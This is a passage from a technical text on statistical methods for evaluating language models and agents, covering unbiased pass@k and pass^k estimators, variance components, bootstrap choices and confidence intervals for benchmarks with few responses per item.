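where Pᵢ is the fitted probability that the model solves item i. For a model with a 50 percent chance on each of 100 items, this is 1/25, or 0.04. For a model with a 95 percent chance on each, it is 0.21, because nearly all its answers are right and they reveal little about how able it is. If the true variance of ability is 1, the chapter's measure of reliability is 0.96 for the weaker model and 0.79 for the stronger one. A model that solves everything has no finite ability estimate at all.

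The chapter treats item difficulties as known when it fits the abilities. If the evaluator estimates them from the same few models, subtracting squared standard errors isn't enough to recover the true ability variance. Suppose ten models, with a true ability variance of 1, each answer 500 well-matched items once. The squared standard errors are only about 0.01, but estimating abilities and difficulties jointly stretches all ability differences by a factor of about 10/9, which raises their variance by roughly 23 percent. Adding items makes the squared standard errors negligible but doesn't reduce the stretching. The evaluator has to take the difficulties from a separate, larger set of models, or use conditional or marginal likelihood.

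### At least one success in k attempts

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at an item succeeds, averaged over the items. For an item with success probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The plug-in estimate replaces p with the observed success rate p̂.

Suppose p is 0.2 and an evaluator collects five responses to estimate pass@5. The true value is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

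| Right answers out of five | Probability | Plug-in pass@5 | Unbiased pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.328 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The plug-in estimate is too low because the curve flattens as p̂ rises. An unlucky set of responses lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky set raises it.

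Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the correction that is now standard. If c of the K responses are right, the estimate for the item is

1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k)

C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the K responses, and C(K − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. The formula therefore gives the share of sets of k responses that contain at least one success. With one right answer out of five, four of the ten pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 0.4, compared with a plug-in value of 0.36.

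The paper introduced Codex, an early code-writing model, and used 200 responses to each of 164 problems to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Even with 200 responses per problem, the plug-in estimate can be too low on average when k is that large. For a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time, the true pass@100 is 0.63, but the plug-in estimate would average about 0.55.

The unbiased estimate varies more from one evaluation to the next than the plug-in estimate does. In the example with five responses, its standard deviation for a single item is 0.47, compared with 0.38. Averaging over items reduces this variation but not the plug-in estimate's bias. If every item had a success probability of 0.2, the unbiased estimate would have the smaller average squared error on any benchmark with at least four items.

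For two attempts, the connection with response noise is exact. Since 1 − (1 − p)² equals p + p(1 − p), averaging over items gives

pass@2 = μ + W

The plug-in estimate of pass@2 is therefore too low by W/K, the same amount as the plug-in estimate of W.

This can create a false difference between models. Suppose one model has an average score of 0.5 and a W of 0.2, while another has an average score of 0.6 and a W of 0.1. Both have a pass@2 of 0.70. With two responses per item, the plug-in estimates would converge to 0.60 and 0.65, so the more consistent model would seem better.

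Comparisons before and after training are especially prone to this error, because with plug-in estimates from a few responses, a gain in consistency alone could look like a gain in pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox, a benchmark with about 100 tasks in each of five business scenarios. On the banking tasks, the average success rate rose from 48 to 62 percent. Across all tasks, however, pass@5 computed with the unbiased formula didn't differ significantly, and pass@20 was almost the same. They concluded that training had mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

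The formula also requires the K responses to be independent attempts at the same item. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against treating the test cases for a single program as separate attempts. A program that passes eight of its ten tests counts as one failed attempt, not eight successes and two failures.

### Success on every attempt

Someone who relies on an agent every day may care more about whether it succeeds every time. The usual measure is *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is pᵏ for one item. Here the plug-in estimate is too high, because the curve gets steeper as p̂ rises. The unbiased estimate is the share of sets of k responses that are all right:

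C(c, k) / C(K, k)

In Miller's uniform example, with five responses per item and k = 5, the methods converge to:

| Method | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Unbiased formula on each item, then average | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Plug-in on each item, then average | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Benchmark average put into the formula | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The last row shows a separate mistake that collecting more responses doesn't fix. Putting the benchmark average into the formula treats all items as equally hard, which produces errors in the opposite direction from the plug-in bias.

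Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, show how large this second error can be on real tasks. They ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and applied the unbiased formulas to each problem. One agent, based on DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4 percent of problems on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. Using 34.4 percent as the success rate for every problem would give 88 and 0.5 percent instead. A stronger agent, based on Devstral-2, had an average score of 63.5 percent, a pass@5 of 76.2 percent and a pass^5 of 49.1 percent.

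When k equals K, the unbiased formulas reduce to counting the items with at least one success and those with no failures. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages, does this with three attempts per task. On one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not get all three attempts right on any task. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also uses three attempts and reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3.

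The gap between these two measures is another form of W. For three attempts, 1 − (1 − p)³ − p³ equals 3p(1 − p), so

pass@3 − pass^3 = 3W

With three responses per item, plug-in estimates would make this gap a third too small. The agents would look more consistent than they are.

The unbiased formula can give an estimate far from the true value for a single item. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents that search for information, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials contains only successes, so the estimated pass^8 is 2.2 percent. The paper describes this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17 percent.

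The formula is still unbiased. An agent with a true success rate of 80 percent gets exactly eight successes in about 30 percent of evaluations, and the estimate is then 2.2 percent. With nine successes it is 20 percent, and with ten it is 100 percent. Over all possible results the estimate averages 17 percent, whereas the plug-in estimate averages 29 percent. The 2.2 percent makes sense as part of an average over many tasks, but not as a forecast for one task.

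### More attempts than responses

The unbiased formulas can't be used when k is larger than K, because K responses don't contain a subset of size k. No other formula can replace them without further assumptions, because K responses per item determine only the first K moments of the distribution of success probabilities.

The data still limit the possible values of pass@k when k is larger than K. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) gives simple limits based on q₀, the share of items on which all K responses fail. The share of items on which k attempts would all fail must lie between q₀ raised to the power k/K and q₀ itself. In the uniform example with five responses per item, q₀ is 1/6, so the limits for ten attempts are 1/36 and 1/6. This puts pass@10 between 83 and 97 percent, and its true value is 91 percent. For 100 attempts, the range widens to between 83 and almost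 100 percent.

The shares of items with one, two or more successes can narrow the range, and for some results they leave a single value. The limits of the range are calculated as if the shares were known exactly. On a real benchmark the shares are estimates, so limits calculated directly from them are not a confidence interval, according to the paper. Running the hardest items more often doesn't by itself solve the problem. An evaluator who needs pass@10 without assuming a shape for the distribution should collect at least ten responses per item.

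## Which intervals are safe with one to five responses per item?

Extra responses cost money, so an evaluator may have to compute an interval for a benchmark average from only one to five responses per item. Which interval is safe depends on the quantity it is meant to cover.

| Target | K = 1 | K = 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| New items | Item-clustered standard error | Item-clustered standard error |
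| Fixed benchmark | Upper bound on the standard error | √(Ŵ/(NK)), with the corrected Ŵ |

### New items

For the new-items target, the evaluator uses the item-clustered standard error, which is the standard deviation of the N item averages divided by √N. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the benchmark average when there are many items. With few items, the multiplier should come from the t-distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives 1.98 for 100 items and 2.26 for ten.

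In Miller's uniform example with N = 100 and K = 2, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points, so the interval around an average score of 50 runs from about 42 to 58.

The bootstrap gives nearly the same answer. The evaluator draws N items at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, keeps all K responses to each item together, and computes the average score. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times and uses the range of the middle 95 percent of the averages as the interval. Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for a plain average, but it helps with more complicated scores. To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same draw of items for both in each repetition.

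In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, 95% intervals from this bootstrap contained the true score for new problems 93.5% to 94.8% of the time.

### The fixed benchmark

For the score on these items alone, the standard error is √(Ŵ/(NK)), where Ŵ is the estimate of W that divides by K − 1. In the uniform example with N = 100 and K = 2, the standard error is 2.9 points and the interval runs from about 44 to 56.

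Sometimes only the item-clustered standard error is available, for instance because an evaluation library saved item averages and discarded the individual scores. It is a conservative substitute. On a fixed set of items, its square has expected value (B + W/K)/N, where B is the variance of the true means of these N items. B can't be negative, so on average the substitute variance is at least the correct W/(NK). This holds even if nobody drew the items at random. The substitute interval is wider than the correct one by a factor of

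√((B + W/K) / (W/K)) = √(1 + KB/W)

| Responses per item (K) | Uniform example | Median components in Zhou and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

The factor grows with K because extra responses shrink the correct interval toward zero but don't remove B from the substitute. An evaluator who collects five responses per item and uses the substitute therefore loses most of the benefit of the extra responses.

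Intervals built for the fixed benchmark are unsafe to use for the expected score on new problems. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, they contained that score only 12 to 48 percent of the time.

### One response per item

At K = 1 the scores can't separate W from B, but right-or-wrong scores do limit how large W can be. Let μ be the model's expected score on these N items. The two components add up to μ(1 − μ), and B is at least zero, so W is at most μ(1 − μ). Therefore

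Var(benchmark average, items fixed) ≤ μ(1 − μ) / N

The evaluator substitutes the observed average for μ. A model that solves 60 of 100 items has a standard error of at most √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points. This is the textbook formula for a proportion, and at K = 1 it is also the item-clustered standard error, apart from a factor of √(N/(N − 1)). The evaluator can therefore use the same interval for both targets, but its width is exact for new items and only an upper limit for the fixed benchmark.

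The bound is exact if all items are equally hard for the model. Otherwise it is too wide by a factor of √(1 + B/W), which is 1.2 in the uniform example. The variance components that Zhou and colleagues estimated for 16 models on LeetCode problems imply factors from about 1.5 for Gemini 3 Flash to 4.5 for Qwen-Turbo. With one run on each of their 99 problems, the bound for Qwen-Turbo would be 4.8 points and the actual standard error about 1.1. The bound can be arbitrarily loose, because W is zero for a model that always gives the same answer to a given item. The scores from a single run can't rule that out, so they can't show that the standard error is above zero.

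Information about item difficulty tightens the bound. Suppose the evaluator divided the 100 items into an easy half and a hard half before testing the model, which then solved 90 percent of the easy items and 30 percent of the hard ones. Applying the bound to each half and averaging gives (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15 instead of 0.24, and the standard error falls from 4.9 to 3.9 points. The grouping must not depend on the scores under analysis, because grouping items by whether this model solved them would make the bound zero.

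The same inequality gives a conservative interval for the fixed benchmark at larger K. Since W is at most μ(1 − μ), the variance of the fixed-benchmark average is at most μ(1 − μ)/(NK), which is the pooled formula. For new items, this variance is much too small. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, pooled intervals contained the fixed-benchmark score at least 99.6 percent of the time and the score for new problems only 60 to 72 percent of the time.

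At K = 5, the pooled interval for the uniform example is 1.2 times as wide as the correct fixed-benchmark interval, while the item-clustered one is 1.9 times as wide. The pooled interval is therefore the better substitute if the K responses to each item are independent, but the item-clustered interval is safer if they aren't.

### Three bootstraps

Evaluators can resample whole items, responses within items, or both. These are different procedures with different variances. For the uniform example with N = 100, the standard errors in percentage points are:

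| What the bootstrap resamples | Variance it estimates | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole items | (B + W/K)/N | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Responses within each item | (1 − 1/K)W/(NK) | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Items, then responses within them | (B + W/K)/N + (1 − 1/K)W/(NK) | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The correct values are 4.1 and 3.4 for new items, and 2.9 and 1.8 for the fixed benchmark. Only the bootstrap of whole items matches either target.

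Resampling responses within items repeats the Neyman–Scott bias. The bootstrap treats an item's K observed scores as its whole distribution, so it uses the plug-in variance, which is on average (K − 1)/K times the true variance. More bootstrap repetitions don't remove this bias. At K = 1, every draw returns the same score, so the interval has zero width.

The evaluator can correct this by drawing K − 1 responses from each item instead of K. The variance of the resampled item average is then the plug-in variance divided by K − 1. Since the plug-in variance is W(K − 1)/K on average, the result is W/K on average. With two responses per item, this means picking one of the two at random.

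Resampling at both levels counts some of the response noise twice. The variance of the observed item averages already includes W/K, and resampling responses within each item adds another (1 − 1/K)W/K. In the uniform example, this extra variance is 25 percent of the correct variance at K = 2 and 23 percent at K = 5. It is zero at K = 1, where each item has only one response to draw.

The excess was small on the LeetCode problems because W was small. Zhou and colleagues still resampled at both levels because the extra width roughly offsets the slight narrowness of the bootstrap with 99 problems. Coverage for new problems was 94.9 to 95.6 percent. The choice of resampling method hardly affected their leaderboard. Resampling at both levels separated three of the 15 adjacent pairs of models, and resampling whole problems separated three or four, depending on the random seed.

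The excess is larger in comparisons between similar models, where the between-item variance of the difference is close to zero. If it is exactly zero, resampling at both levels overestimates the variance by 50 percent at K = 2 and 80 percent at K = 5. The intervals for the difference are then 22 and 34 percent too wide, respectively, so the evaluator may miss a real improvement.

*ChunkTrust* (2026), a robotics paper, reports one interval from resampling tasks and another from resampling attempts within tasks. It tests a way of adapting how long a robot follows each planned sequence of actions before it plans again. Across 2,000 attempts at 50 simulated tasks, the method raised the success rate by 6.8 points, with a 95% interval from 3.75 to 9.95 when the bootstrap resampled whole tasks. For the 1,240 pairs of attempts with identical starting conditions, the gain was 7.6 points, with an interval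 from 5.1 to 10.1 when the bootstrap resampled attempts within each combination of task and difficulty setting. The two intervals use different data, so comparing their widths doesn't isolate the effect of the resampling method. They also support different claims, because only the first allows for a different choice of tasks. Each combination had 20 pairs, so the Neyman–Scott bias makes the second interval only about 2.5 percent too narrow.

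### A formula that counts response noise twice

The double counting can also happen without a bootstrap. Zhang and colleagues build a 95% interval from the variance formula B/N + W/(NK), but they estimate B with the variance of the observed item averages. With many items, the B term approaches (B + W/K)/N, which is already the whole variance for new items. The W term then adds about (W − W/K)/(NK) when it should add nothing, so the variance is too large by the same amount as with resampling at both levels.

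In the uniform example, the excess is again 25 percent of the variance at K = 2. At the 50 responses per item that Zhang and colleagues collected, the excess is about 4 percent of the variance and 2 percent of the width. They report a standard error of 1.00 point for Llama 3.1 8B on the reasoning benchmark MuSR, and leaving out the extra term would lower it to about 0.98.

Their variance formula and their conclusions about the value of repeated responses are correct. The interval is a problem only when an evaluator uses it with a small K. Dropping the W term fixes this and leaves the item-clustered standard error.

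### The spread of whole-benchmark scores

An evaluator can also run the whole benchmark K times and divide the standard deviation of the K scores by √K to get a standard error for their average. This standard error applies to the fixed benchmark, because every run uses the same items.

With the K − 1 divisor, the estimated variance is unbiased but can be very noisy. Wang's simulation used 100 items with five responses each, and every response had a success probability of 0.5. The five overall scores give only four degrees of freedom, so the run-level variance estimate is typically wrong by about 71 percent. The item-level estimate uses 100 sets of five scores and is typically wrong by about 3 percent. The run-level estimate therefore has about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate.

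An interval based on overall scores must use the t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom to allow for this noise. The multiplier is 2.8 for five runs, 4.3 for three and 12.7 for two. With five runs, the interval is on average 1.3 times as wide as one that uses the true variance. With three runs it is almost twice as wide, and with two it is more than five times as wide.

One advantage of overall scores is that they can reflect disturbances that affect every item in a run, which item-level formulas almost entirely miss. Wang notes that the run-level and item-level calculations agree only if randomness acts separately on each item. The random choices a model makes while answering meet this condition, but the random seed used to train it doesn't, because a lucky seed can improve many answers at once. For training seeds, the item-level formula gives the variance that would result from redrawing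 the seed for every item.

Suppose that each of five runs shifts all the expected scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of 2 points, perhaps because the provider changed something between runs. In the uniform example, the fixed-benchmark standard errors are then:

| Items (N) | Item-level formula | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.91 |

The formula's error is small with 100 items but grows to a factor of five with 10,000, because adding items averages out response noise and leaves any shift that all the items share. The item-clustered standard error doesn't account for the shift either, since moving every item average by the same amount doesn't change their spread.

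An evaluator can look for shared shifts by comparing N times the variance of the K overall scores with Ŵ. If responses are independent, the two should be close. With five runs, random variation alone will make the ratio of the first to the second exceed 2.4 about one time in 20. For right-or-wrong scores, this ratio is Cochran's Q divided by its degrees of freedom. Zhou and colleagues computed Q for 14 models, and their totals imply an average ratio of 0.76 with the detailed prompt and 0.96 with the minimal one. The overall scores therefore varied no more than the item-level formula predicts.

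That result is weaker than it looks because the five runs were separate requests in a single batch job, and the provider may have processed them in any order. If the service changed over the hours of the job, the change might not line up with the run numbers. Zhou and colleagues suggest recording the time of each request or interleaving the runs.

A null test is another way to check the intervals. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model before looking for changes between models. The true difference is zero, so intervals that often exclude zero are too narrow. Collecting the two samples on different days would also reveal changes in the service.

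### Cached responses and reused seeds

Dividing by K − 1 doesn't help when responses to the same item depend on one another. A provider may answer a repeated request with a stored copy of an earlier response, and an evaluator who sends the same random seed with every repeat may get the same answer K times.

Suppose K is 2 and, on a random fifth of the items, the second response is a copy of the first. The two responses in a copied pair do not differ, so the estimate of W falls by 20 percent. The true variance of the benchmark average rises by 20 percent, because a copied pair carries only as much information as one response. The fixed-benchmark standard error is then 18 percent too small.

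The item-clustered standard error remains correct for new items. It uses only the item averages, and their spread includes the additional noise because an average of two copies varies as much as a single response. It also remains conservative for the fixed benchmark. The pooled interval is no longer guaranteed to be conservative there, because it assumes NK independent responses.

If a provider returned the same cached response every time, the estimate of W would be near zero and the intraclass correlation near 1. Of the models Zhou and colleagues tested, only Qwen-Turbo came close, with a correlation of 0.95. A model that answers consistently without caching would produce the same numbers.

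### Items from the same source

When a benchmark asks several questions about one passage or uses variants of one question, the item-clustered standard error is usually too small for new items. The evaluator should resample whole groups of related items or use the equivalent formula for clustered standard errors. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics questions into ten languages, Miller found that accounting for the groups made the standard error 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it was 1.1 times as large.

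Two of Kaplan's sets of safety tests each contain 30 questions, each worded six ways. The answers to different wordings of a question are correlated, so he resamples the 30 questions rather than the 180 prompts.

Resampling groups works poorly when there are few of them. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of grade-school mathematics questions from templates. Every simulated evaluation had 100 problems and 16 responses to each, but the number of templates varied.

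| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of 95% interval, resampling templates | Coverage of 95% interval, treating problems as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 98% | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 97% | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 93% | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 85% | 51% |

The interval that treats problems as independent stayed about 13.5 points wide while the true spread of the scores more than tripled. With sixteen responses per problem, there was little response noise, so the uncertainty the interval missed came from the choice of templates.

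Qiu also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 software problems come from 12 code repositories. Resampling repositories gave 91 percent coverage with eight repositories, 82 percent with four, and 53 percent with two. With one repository, coverage was zero because every resample contains the same repository and the interval has no width.

When a benchmark has too few sources to reveal how much sources differ, earlier results can fill the gap. If each source supplies V problems and the correlation between problem scores from one source is ρ, Qiu multiplies the ordinary standard error by

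√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

A pilot on other mathematics questions gave a ρ of 0.74. With ten variants per template, the multiplier is 2.77, which raises the standard error from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. On the concentrated designs, this correction restored coverage for average scores to between 93 and 98 percent on GSM-Symbolic and to 94 or 95 percent on SWE-bench Verified. It worked less well for pass@16, where coverage was 76 percent with ten templates.

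The pilot should use about as many responses per item as the evaluation it informs. Response noise lowers the correlation between item averages, so a ρ estimated from 16 responses per item would be too high for an evaluation with two responses per item, and the interval would be too wide.

None of this affects the fixed-benchmark interval as long as response noise is independent across items.

### Too few items for a normal interval

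An interval of 1.96 standard errors assumes that the benchmark average is roughly normal, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large N, and that the standard error is well estimated. Both assumptions can fail when N is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 right-or-wrong evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 independent questions and one response to each. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95% coverage.

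This shortfall at N = 100 is about as large as the one from using the plug-in variance for a fixed benchmark at K = 5. Unlike the Neyman–Scott bias, it disappears as the number of items grows.

The normal interval performs worst when accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent. If a model solves 20 out of 20 items, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100 percent. If it solves 17, 18 or 19, the interval extends above 100 percent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior on accuracy instead. For 20 out of 20, both have a lower limit of about 84 percent. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which starts at 83 percent, guarantees its coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

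The Bayesian intervals did well partly because the main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. Under that condition, their average coverage is exactly right for any number of items. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations in which the two distributions differed. Bayesian coverage was still generally at least as good as that of the normal interval, a smaller but useful advantage.

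These replacements suit one response per item. Chandrahas warns that the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals assume independent scores. If a model solves each of 20 items five times out of five, entering 100 successes out of 100 gives a lower limit of 96 percent. That limit is defensible for the fixed benchmark if the responses are independent, but not for new items. Entering 20 out of 20 is safe for new items, because an average of five responses varies no more than a single response does. It also avoids the zero-width interval that the item-clustered formula would give.

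A hierarchical Bayesian model can use all the responses. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related questions with a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own success probability. In small samples, intervals from this model had the right coverage, but ordinary and clustered normal intervals did not. The same mathematics applies to repeated responses if items replace the groups and each item's K responses replace the questions. The simulated data again matched the model and its priors, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when the success probabilities follow a different distribution from the one assumed.

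### Ten tasks for a humanoid robot

In some evaluations, correcting the Neyman–Scott bias barely changes the conclusion. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests language models that control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

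If each task is an item and each scored attempt a response, N and K are both 10. Suppose a model succeeds in half of the 100 scored attempts, and its success rates vary between tasks as much as in the uniform example. For these ten tasks, the plug-in standard error would be 3.9 points and the corrected one 4.1. For new tasks of the same kind, the standard error would be 10 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 27 to 73 percent with the t-multiplier of 2.26 for ten tasks.

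More scenes per task would hardly narrow that interval. Twenty attempts at each of the ten tasks would reduce the standard error only from 10.0 to 9.6 points, whereas spreading the original 100 attempts over 20 tasks, with five scenes each, would reduce it to 7.6. The results provide limited evidence about household and industrial work in general because they cover only ten tasks, which may not be representative.

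All ten attempts at a task rely on the same notes and code from the practice sessions, so a mistake in the notes or a lucky discovery could affect all ten. The differences between scenes don't include this shared luck, so even with the corrected Ŵ, an interval for these ten tasks would be too narrow as a forecast of what would happen if the model started again. To measure this noise, Artificial Analysis would have to let the model practise each task again from scratch.
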